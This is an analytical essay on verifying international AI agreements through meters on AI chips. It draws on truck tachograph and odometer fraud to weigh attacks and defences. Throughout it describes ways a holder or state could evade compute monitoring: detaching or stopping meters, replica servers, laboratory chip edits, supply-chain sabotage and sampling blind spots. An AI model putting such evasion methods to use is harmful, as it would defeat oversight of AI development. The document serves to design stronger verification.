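An inspector would use readings from power sensors, the most familiar of the outside instruments, to estimate how much work the chips had done, then subtract the jobs the holder had declared. Any large remainder would need explaining. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

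Ansari considers coarse power monitoring deployable today, but found no published study of how often it mistakes other heavy computing for AI training. That gap matters less when an inspector is checking a claim that a chip stayed idle, because any substantial power use contradicts the claim, whatever the chip was computing.

Network taps record data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting them on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the traffic. Inspectors would keep the hashes and the holder would keep the traffic. An inspector could later pick a stretch of traffic to check in a secure facility, and the holder could not substitute different data without changing the hash.

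This would help catch the results of a secret job as they left the building, but it would not directly detect the job. It also depends on someone watching the site for other connections. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Monfared and colleagues tested a way to measure use without trusting any counter. An outsider sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which should arrive late if the chip is busy with something else. They call the results heuristic indicators and do not claim proof. The method works only if the chip is switched on and connected, so it could not monitor a chip in a shipping crate.

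### How the truck and car cases compare

Regulators dealt with tachographs and odometers in nearly opposite ways. They strengthened the tachograph, and cheats began tampering further from the device, at the gearbox instead of the cable. They required better protection for odometers but did not test it. Belgium and the Netherlands stored copies of odometer readings where sellers could not reach them.

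Tachographs and odometers are protected differently, so their remaining weaknesses differ. Tachograph fraud is mostly under-recording, or correct recording under the wrong name. It resembles rollback only when a fitter sets the clock back. Odometers can still be rolled back. Registers limit how far a seller can lower the reading, but they don't help against a kilometre filter that has hidden distance from the start. A chip meter would need both a protected device and outside copies of its readings, because a holder would use whichever kind of fraud was easier.

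In both histories, comparing the meter with a record made elsewhere exposed frauds that inspecting the meter alone might have missed. The Spanish police caught the reprogrammed truck by looking up the workshop's old settings, and Belgian inspectors found lowered odometers by looking up Dutch readings.

The share of Dutch imports with lowered odometers appears to have halved under the Belgian checks. This is the best measurement of how well a remedy worked for either device, and no generation of tachograph has a comparable figure. The vehicle cases are therefore a better guide to which attacks to expect on a chip meter than to how well any defence would work.

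The table matches vehicle failures with their likely counterparts in a chip meter. The last two columns are inference, since no such meter is in use.

| Vehicle failure | Vehicle remedy | Chip counterpart | Strength of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator gives a genuine sensor false motion | Comparison with satellite speed | Power reaches the chip without passing the sensor | Strong for outside sensors, weak for counters inside the chip |
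| Fitter resets the clock or pairs a doctored sensor | Logs of calibrations and pairings, surprise second calibration | Technician resets, updates or replaces the meter | Strong |
| Driver blames a dead card, or enters a false ferry crossing | 15-day limit on driving without a card, position records | Holder blames a power cut or a failed meter | Strong during shipping, weaker in a data centre |
| Several generations of tachograph in use together | Replacement deadlines | Chips with and without meters in use together | Strong |
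| Approved unit turns out to have a flaw | Mandatory software update | Flaw in the chip's security hardware | Strong, and costlier to fix |
| Record leaves out towns and detailed speeds | Dated satellite positions | Meter stores only a running total | Strong |
| Filter produces a low but consistent mileage history | No remedy in the registers | Meter undercounts from its first day | Strong, but power use could expose it |

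### False input to a genuine meter

A power sensor on a server's supply cable is as exposed to tampering as a motion sensor on a gearbox, because power can reach the chip by another route. Petrie and Aarne write that how far a measurement can be trusted depends partly on whether it is made inside the secure enclosure. They also warn that a retrofitted meter may be easier for an attacker to separate from its chip.

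A counter on the chip has no exposed cable because its signal never leaves the silicon, and interfering with that signal would probably take specialised laboratory equipment. The gearbox simulator is therefore a poor precedent for attacks on these counters. Odometer fraud is a better one, because the host's software may alter a correct count before passing it on.

An interlock would also reduce what a cheat gains by breaking the meter, because a chip that receives all its data through the interlock would be useless without it. A truck, by contrast, still drives with a broken tachograph. This protection would fail if someone could give the chip another route for data, so the enclosure would have to protect every connection.

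### Repairs, resets and convenient faults

Chip meters would need maintenance, as tachographs do. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept a software update only when enough parties on an agreed list have approved it. This improves on the workshop card, which one dishonest fitter can use alone.

Joint approval of software doesn't settle who may open the enclosure when a chip fails. If 5 per cent of chips needed a repair each year, technicians would open 5 per cent of enclosures holding a single chip, but about 97 per cent of racks with 72 chips sealed together. Each visit would be a chance to swap a part. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that a rack could keep working after a few failures. The meter should also log every replacement, unlike the smart tachograph, which stores only the first and last sensor pairings of a day.

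Faults would be harder to use as an excuse in a data centre than on the road. A driver needs only one card to fail, while somebody hiding a large training run needs hundreds of meters to fail together. If 1 per cent of meters failed each year, as driver cards do, a group of a thousand would have about one failure every five weeks, so a thousand failures in one week would have to share a cause.

Shipping cuts off every chip's power and network connection for a legitimate reason. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any chip that stops sending it. Every chip in transit would stop, so the meters would need batteries and would have to store the signals and deliver them on arrival.

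### Old chips and flawed chips

AI chips already include the mix of old and new devices that made roadside tachograph checks difficult, since NVIDIA's attestation service excludes Hopper chips. But chips have the advantage of becoming outdated sooner than trucks, which last about ten years. Petrie and Aarne use a study of NVIDIA's sales to estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI within 2.7 to 3.9 years, because newer chips outnumber and outperform it.

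An international agreement might remove that advantage if it restricted the production of new chips, because old chips without meters would then stay valuable for longer. The EU exempted domestic trucks from its deadlines for replacing tachographs. A similar exemption for chips that never cross a border would be a poor idea, because a forbidden training run can take place within one country.

Flaws found after approval could be far more expensive to fix in chips than in tachographs. A workshop can install new software in a vulnerable tachograph, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that designers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's hardware after manufacture. It puts the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. It also cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies, so flaws are common even in products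 from experienced companies.

Inspectors could replace a flawed outside meter without scrapping the chip, which is a good reason to keep the two separate. If both sides must approve every software update, though, a government that benefits from a flaw can block its repair. Hauliers can only delay a tachograph patch until their next inspection.

### Too little detail and no second source

A meter that stored only a running total would repeat the mistake of the first digital tachographs, which did not record the towns that inspectors had used to catch false distances. Storage limits no longer justify leaving out such detail, since one power reading per second, at two bytes each, would fill about 63 megabytes in a year.

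A holder might refuse to hand over a detailed trace of a chip's power use on grounds of confidentiality, since Petrie and Aarne note that power use can help identify the type of job the chip is running. The hashing method of Cankaya and colleagues suggests a compromise in which the meter stores the full trace and gives inspectors only its hash. Inspectors could later choose a few hours at random to check in a secure facility. It is unknown whether holders would accept even that.

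Inspectors would need a second measurement to expose a meter that had undercounted from the start. Another copy of the count inside the same device would be weak protection, because fraudsters could alter both. The German technology publisher heise investigated a fraud in which dealers sold used Seagate hard drives as new, with the usual count of operating hours reset. heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* reports that Seagate thought a second log in the drive was probably still correct. Fraudsters later altered that log too, according to heise's *Even more sophisticated*, and only the hours recorded for parts such as the individual read heads still revealed the drives' age.

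For a chip, the building's power supply is a more independent source, but its precision matters. Suppose a thousand H100s do approved work for a month at 40 per cent of their full rate, and inspectors ignore discrepancies of up to 5 per cent. The holder could hide 36 hours of computing that month, enough for five runs at the draft agreement's 10²² threshold. Hiding a run of 10²⁴ operations within the same margin would take about 19 months. A coarse second source would therefore help against the largest runs but do very little against small ones. The smart tachograph's satellite check has a similar limit, since it ignores speed differences below 10 km/h.

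### What nobody sees from the road

Cameras and toll gates may record a truck whose driver breaks the rules, but someone can misuse a chip inside any suitable building. A data centre's power meters, cooling system and network logs could also provide evidence, but one operator may control all of them.

Large numbers of chips use power and give off heat, which are hard to hide. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day according to Ansari, or 150 kW on average. A thousand H100s at full power would draw around 700 kW, excluding cooling and host machines. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect data centres by their heat. But many factories use that much electricity, so power and heat would probably expose a huge secret site more easily than a hall with a thousand chips.

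### The two readings again

These differences matter most when a chip is moved between sites and inspectors find the same total at both. If nobody lowered the count on the way, equal readings show that the meter recorded no use in transit. But the chip could still have run with its meter stopped, just as a driver who blocks his tachograph's motion sensor leaves the same record as one who parks.

The table lists further evidence that could distinguish between the possible histories. Its entries are inferred from the designs and the vehicle cases, assuming the cheat has not forged any seals.

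| Evidence | Chip stayed idle | Chip ran, meter off | Chip ran, meter on but detached | Chip ran, count later restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total at each site | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Meter's own dated signals | Complete | Gap | Complete | Show the higher count, unless altered too |
| Seal joining the meter to the chip | Intact | May be intact | Broken | May be intact |
| Seals on the crate | Intact | Broken | Broken | Broken |

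The dated signals would be the most direct remedy for a stopped meter. A battery-powered meter could sign an entry every hour with the time and the current total, so a week's journey should produce 168 entries. A thousand H100s could pass the 10²² threshold during a seven-hour gap, but a single missing entry would not give them enough time.

A complete set of entries proves only that the meter was running. Someone might have detached it from the chip so that it recorded no usage, much as a gearbox simulator leaves a genuine sensor registering no movement. So the meter also needs a seal or enclosure that keeps it attached to the chip, and the second inspector has to examine that seal or enclosure.

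An inspector must also confirm that he is looking at the right chip. The truck firms that used ghosting showed inspectors correct charts for the wrong driver, and a recent American case suggests an equivalent for chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing machines during an inspection. An inspector could guard against this by switching the chip on and having it sign a random number with its private key. A replica with the right sticker would fail this test unless someone had extracted the key from the real chip.

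Remote location checks would not fill the gap. Avellar and Grunewald favour timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. They acknowledge that this method reveals little about chips during shipping and warehousing. A chip in a crate does not reply, and neither does one running in a third building without a connection to those servers.

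Wear could serve as an imperfect second source, because use ages a chip whether or not anyone counts it. Some researchers have designed a "silicon odometer", a circuit that ages predictably enough to show how long a chip has operated. Most chips do not have one, so Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, looked for wear in ordinary memory. Their method correctly classified 84.1 per cent of small processors with the equivalent of five years' use, but only 72.9 per cent of those with five months' use.

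A week of continuous use is much harder to detect. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 298 programmable chips at a particle accelerator slowed by a median of 0.064 per cent in 280 days. At that rate, a chip would slow by 0.0016 per cent in a week, which is less than the smallest error in the paper's forecasts of normal ageing, 0.002 per cent. Some circuits recovered a little speed, perhaps because a software change had reduced the load on them. AI chips are newer and run hotter, so they may age differently, but a seven-hour run would almost certainly cause too little wear to measure.

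Journey time could be simpler evidence that the chips were not used in transit. Suppose the two data centres are eight hours apart by road, including the driver's break, and the chips arrive nine hours after inspectors seal the crates. One spare hour is not enough to unload and connect a thousand H100s, which fill about 125 servers, let alone run them for seven hours. The same check exposed a false distance on a paper chart, and it needs no meter on the chip. If a week were allowed for the same trip, the journey time could no longer rule out use along the way.

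In Europe, the truck carrying the chips would probably have a smart tachograph, and its stored positions could help reveal a detour. They would not show whether the crates had stayed on board.

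## What changes when the cheat is a state

Tachograph fraud suggests that a state could defeat a chip meter, but the argument is weaker than it seems. Hauliers have defeated certified tachographs for decades, often to save no more than a second driver's wages. Extending this to states and chip meters relies on three plausible premises: a state has more skill and money than a haulier, its motive is at least as strong, and a chip meter would be no better protected than a tachograph.

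A haulier needs little skill or money to cheat, because he can buy a device that somebody else designed and sells to many hauliers. One device in one truck gives him all the extra hours he wants. A state has more skill and money, but it would gain almost nothing by altering a single H100. It would have to alter about a thousand to pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month.

In the FlexHEG report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that the scale of a physical attack depends on its success rate, its cost and the equipment available. A laboratory that altered ten chips a week and ruined one in ten would need just over two years to produce a thousand working altered chips. The 110 or so ruined chips would cost about $3.5 million, which a state would hardly notice, but inspectors would want to know where they had gone.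 These limits apply only to attacks that have to be repeated on each chip. A flaw in the meter's software might let a state alter every chip it owns with the same few lines of code.

A state may have a stronger motive to cheat than a haulier, but it also has more to lose. DG MOVE, the European Commission's transport department, assumed in the 2011 assessment that a firm's incentive to break the rules grows with the share of its costs that goes to wages. A haulier who is caught pays a fine and keeps driving, but a state may lose the whole agreement, including the restraint it wanted from its rivals.

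Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, borrows a model from cryptography in which a "covert adversary" wants to cheat without anyone finding out. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. But a government that expects a secret lead in AI to settle a contest with its rival might accept a high risk of exposure.

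The premise about protection is nearly right for the device alone. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best secure enclosures now available, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. Ansari quotes a RAND report's warning that the H100's security features do not protect its operation from physical attack. But a chip's surroundings can be much more secure than a truck's. A driver has the truck to himself for weeks, whereas a data centre can have guards, cameras and foreign inspectors.

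### What a state has that a haulier lacks

A state can run laboratories that open a chip's package, place tiny probes on its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. It can also build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret. Cankaya expects an attacker to use only methods that have worked reliably on the copy, although the attacker would still have to beat every layer of the real system at once.

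A government also has authority over the people who might expose its cheating. A haulier has to find a corrupt fitter, but a state can order its technicians to help and its inspectors to ignore the tampering. So local approval of workshops, already a weak point for tachographs, would give a rival state little assurance.

States may help to design and make the meters that are supposed to monitor them. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state might steer the design towards an enclosure that a particular laser attack can defeat. Inspecting the finished product may not reveal such sabotage. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. This left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage.

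Few states could plant a flaw in the leading AI chips today. TSMC dominates their manufacture, and Harack and colleagues point out that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines required to make them. A state outside this supply chain would struggle to plant a flaw, but it might suspect that states inside the chain had done so.

Independent courts can punish a haulier who cheats, but no court has that authority over a state. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, needs the consent of the states it inspects and cannot enforce compliance by itself. Any penalty for cheating depends on other governments, which may disagree about the evidence. A failed check could result from fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs.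 A government with better evidence from a spy might withhold it to protect the spy.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor example of imperfect checks that made cheating harder, though Petrie and Aarne cite it as one. The convention had no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a member.

### What favours the inspectors

Chip inspectors have far fewer places to check than the traffic police do. According to DG MOVE, the six million or so vehicles with tachographs belonged to some 600,000 haulage firms and 330,000 passenger carriers. In almost every member state, at least 80 per cent of the haulage firms had fewer than ten employees. Harack and colleagues put the number of AI chips in data centres in the millions to tens of millions, so chips are not much scarcer than these vehicles, but they are kept close together. A million chips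 would fit into about 13,900 racks of 72, and an inspector can seal or film a rack as one object.

Each chip is also expensive enough to justify good protection. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers could accept an extra hardware cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances and 20 per cent with strong political support. For an H100 at about $31,000, that would allow between $310 and $6,200 for a meter.

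Inspectors from a rival state would have a strong incentive to find cheating, unlike a tachograph workshop, whose customers own the trucks. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used such inspectors. According to Harack and colleagues, states had verified all earlier nuclear weapons agreements with their own satellites and intelligence. They think a state could open a data centre to inspectors more easily than a missile site, because the inspectors would see little beyond the layout, machines and cables they had come to check. A rival's inspectors might still exaggerate a fault or try to steal secrets. Cankaya suggests that the host could require teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

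A fraud that involves more people also has more potential whistleblowers. A haulier may need only a driver and a fitter to cheat. Volkswagen's emissions fraud involved dozens of employees, and Petrie and Aarne think a state's secret operation could involve hundreds of specialists. However, a state can choose loyal staff and keep the others away from inspectors.

### Tamper evidence as the standard

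In an April 2026 analysis, Ansari sorts attackers into three kinds and asks what the hardware should do against each. The table's last column adds the closest match from the vehicle cases.

| Attacker | Likely attacks | What the hardware should do | Closest vehicle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Changing firmware, disguising AI training as other work | Make evasion dearer than compliance | Reprogrammed tachograph |
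| Well-funded group outside government | Upsetting the chip's voltage, reading secrets from its power use | Make evasion dearer than compliance | Supplier of gearbox simulators |
| State | Editing chips in a laboratory, sabotaging their design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find | None |

None of the vehicle frauds involved a state attacking its own meters, so they are direct evidence only about companies and their suppliers. Predicting whether a state would succeed requires extrapolating from them.

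Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit thousands of chips one by one, and sees supply-chain sabotage as the more serious threat. The proposed standard, taken from nuclear inspection, is that a state may be able to attack its own chips, but the attack should leave traces that inspectors can later find. Ansari acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Nuclear material emits radiation that border detectors can pick up, and chips do not.

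Petrie and Aarne reach a similar standard by asking what verification is for. A meter is needed only to catch a state that wants to hide its cheating, since a state willing to break an agreement openly would be found out without one. For that purpose, it is enough that nobody could tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed.

An agreement that also had to prevent future use would need more, such as an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as tamper evidence with enforcement built in, and estimates that it is one to five years away. Tamper-evident enclosures would probably be quicker to build because they need no self-destruct mechanism. Inspectors could start with the seals and round-the-clock cameras already used at nuclear sites.

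A fitter can replace a broken tachograph seal from his own stock, but Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that would be harder to replace. The enclosure generates a secret key from tiny variations in the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting through a wall changes those properties, so the enclosure can no longer produce the key. A replacement enclosure would have a different key, so an inspector could detect the swap.

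The main weakness of tamper evidence is that inspectors may find it too late. A forbidden training run might take only a month. If inspectors came once a year, they would discover the tampering about six months afterwards on average, and the state could have copied the finished model elsewhere by then. Finding a device for cheating a tachograph late still prevents the driver's next illegal trip. But if an agreement is meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of AI, deterrence has to work the first time. Inspectors would need to visit at intervals shorter than a training run, or have cameras and signals that alert them within hours.

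### Monitoring without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya would avoid relying on a sealed meter. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the state under inspection conspires with all its companies to cheat, and that the inspecting state conspires with its own companies to steal secrets. Neither side relies on a processor the other made, even after examining it. Cankaya's reason is that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

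The plan depends on guarded sites instead. Guards or sensors continuously monitor the perimeter, the people who enter and the equipment they touch. Network taps of the kind described earlier supply the hashes for later checks, which work as follows:

1. The inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the holder supplies the matching data to an isolated room in its own data centre.
2. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the holder, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party.
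3. Each set repeats the AI job that the holder says produced the data, and compares the results.
4. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree, and the holder sees exactly what goes out.

If the holder cannot supply data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated job gives a different result, or the computers disagree, the two sides investigate. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones without computing logic, such as a splitter that copies light from one glass fibre into two. An inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope.

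This is like watching trucks from the road instead of trusting the gearbox sensor. It could miss a secret job whose results left by another route, such as faint radio signals. Cankaya thinks it much more realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same leak could carry nearly two million words of plain text a day. Limiting leaks to that rate would therefore not stop a state from secretly using a model already inside.

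An optional memory test might catch some of that use. The inspecting state would fill the machines' memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at random. A machine secretly holding another model would not have room for all the data. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes.

Cankaya wants a system that states could install on existing chips within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware. The proposal is still a draft, and Cankaya describes its account of possible attackers as under-developed. It covers only chips inside a guarded site, so inspectors would have to guard any crates shipped between two data centres or travel with them.

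Other researchers are fairly optimistic about verification, but they don't think it is ready yet. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found plausible answers to every obstacle it identified, but concluded that states would first need more research, including work on thoroughly vetted security features for chips and suitable enclosures.

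### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip to make cheating risky. Let p be the share of chips that a state has altered, d the chance that an inspection recognises an altered chip, and n the number of chips inspected. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is altered and that the inspector recognises it is pd. The chance that this fails to happen n times in a row is (1 − pd)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

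P = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

Cankaya gives this formula for d = 1, where inspections never miss an altered chip. In that case, if a state has altered 1 per cent of its chips, inspecting 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching the state. If inspectors recognise only one in ten of the altered chips they inspect, the chance drops to 26 per cent.

| Chance of recognising an altered chip (d) | Chance of detection with 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance |
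|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.9 | 93% | about 330 |
| 0.5 | 78% | about 600 |
| 0.1 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 3% | about 30,000 |

The difference matters for deterrence. In the covert-adversary model, a 95 per cent chance of detection deters a state if the harm from exposure would be slightly greater than the gain it hopes for. At 26 per cent, the harm would have to be nearly four times that gain.

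Tachograph checks suggest that d could be low for a quick look. DG MOVE acknowledged that many tachograph offences go undetected at the roadside. In trans.info's *HGV driver admits crash facilitated installation of well-hidden tacho switch*, Polish inspectors call a manipulation switch "perfectly hidden", and the driver admits that an earlier accident made it possible to hide the switch. Pluton Logistics' *A fine of more than 17 thousand euros for manipulating the tachograph* describes a Polish truck stopped on a German motorway. Inspectors saw irregularities in the tachograph data, but a specialist workshop had to find the device.

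Workshops sometimes find devices without looking for them. *Kent workshop visit leads to DVSA issuing prohibitions for tachograph manipulation* (trans.info) reports that staff found one in a truck that had come in with electrical faults, and that most such devices are found at the roadside. That may simply be because there are far more roadside checks, even if each is less likely to find a device. If 1 per cent of trucks had a device, a million roadside checks that caught 10 per cent of the devices present (d = 0.1) would find 1,000, while ten thousand workshop examinations with d = 0.9 would find 90.

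Nobody seems to have measured d for either kind of check. For chips, the two sides could measure it before relying on inspections, by hiding some altered chips among normal ones and counting how many the inspectors found. The result would show how much a thorough examination was worth. By the figures in the table, a laboratory test with d = 0.9 would be better value than a quick look with d = 0.1 if it cost less than about nine times as much.

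Sampling is harder in a large fleet. Cankaya rightly says that the number of checks needed to detect a given share of altered chips does not grow with the size of the fleet, but a forbidden run needs a certain number of chips, which is a smaller share of a larger fleet. A thousand altered chips are 1 per cent of 100,000 but only 0.1 per cent of a million, so the larger fleet would need about 3,000 perfect inspections instead of 300. The inspectors must also choose the chips themselves and be suspicious of any that the holder reports as lost or broken.

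More inspections also mean more false alarms. Suppose inspectors examine 3,000 chips with d = 0.1 and wrongly flag one normal chip in a thousand. If 1 per cent of the chips (30) are altered, inspectors should find about three of them and raise about three false alarms. An honest state would also face about three false alarms in every round. As with trucks, a suspicious result at the first check should lead to a closer examination before anyone concludes there was fraud.

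### When every chip has the same flaw

The formula assumes that each inspection is an independent attempt, which may be wrong if a state alters all its chips in the same way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors' test can recognise this alteration. If it can't, it will fail on every altered chip. The chance of detection with 300 inspections is then 10 per cent of 95 per cent, or 9.5 per cent, instead of the 26 per cent the formula predicts. With 3,000 inspections it is still only 10 per cent, while the formula predicts 95 per cent.

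If a cheat alters many devices in the same way, one discovery can expose them all. Iepieleaks' *Dutch inspection and Scania discover sophisticated tacho fraud* describes a box that sent false signals to a truck's tachograph. The cheats had also replaced a chip so that the tachograph would receive signals only from the box, and this chip was very hard to find. Three trucks had the system, seven were ready for it and one was clean. After the discovery, Scania warned all its workshops and the Dutch inspectors obtained equipment to detect the fraud, which raised d in the formula for every truck with that system.

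The formula fails most badly if someone has sabotaged the original design, so that every chip has the same hidden flaw. Examining 300 identical chips then amounts to running one test 300 times, so with d = 0.1 the chance of finding the flaw is still 10 per cent. The formula, with p at 100 per cent, gives the chance of missing it as about one in 50 trillion. Comparing the chips with an approved sample would not help, because the sample has the flaw too. The vulnerable tachographs of 2026 posed the same problem, since every unit with the faulty software matched a version that the authorities had approved.

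To find such a flaw, inspectors would have to examine the design and watch the chips being made. They could also avoid depending on one design. Cankaya would ideally build each network tap from several simple devices with separate supply chains and compare their results, so a saboteur would have to plant matching flaws in all of them. A state gains nothing from a hidden flaw until it runs the chips, and they would still draw power even if all their meters recorded them as idle.
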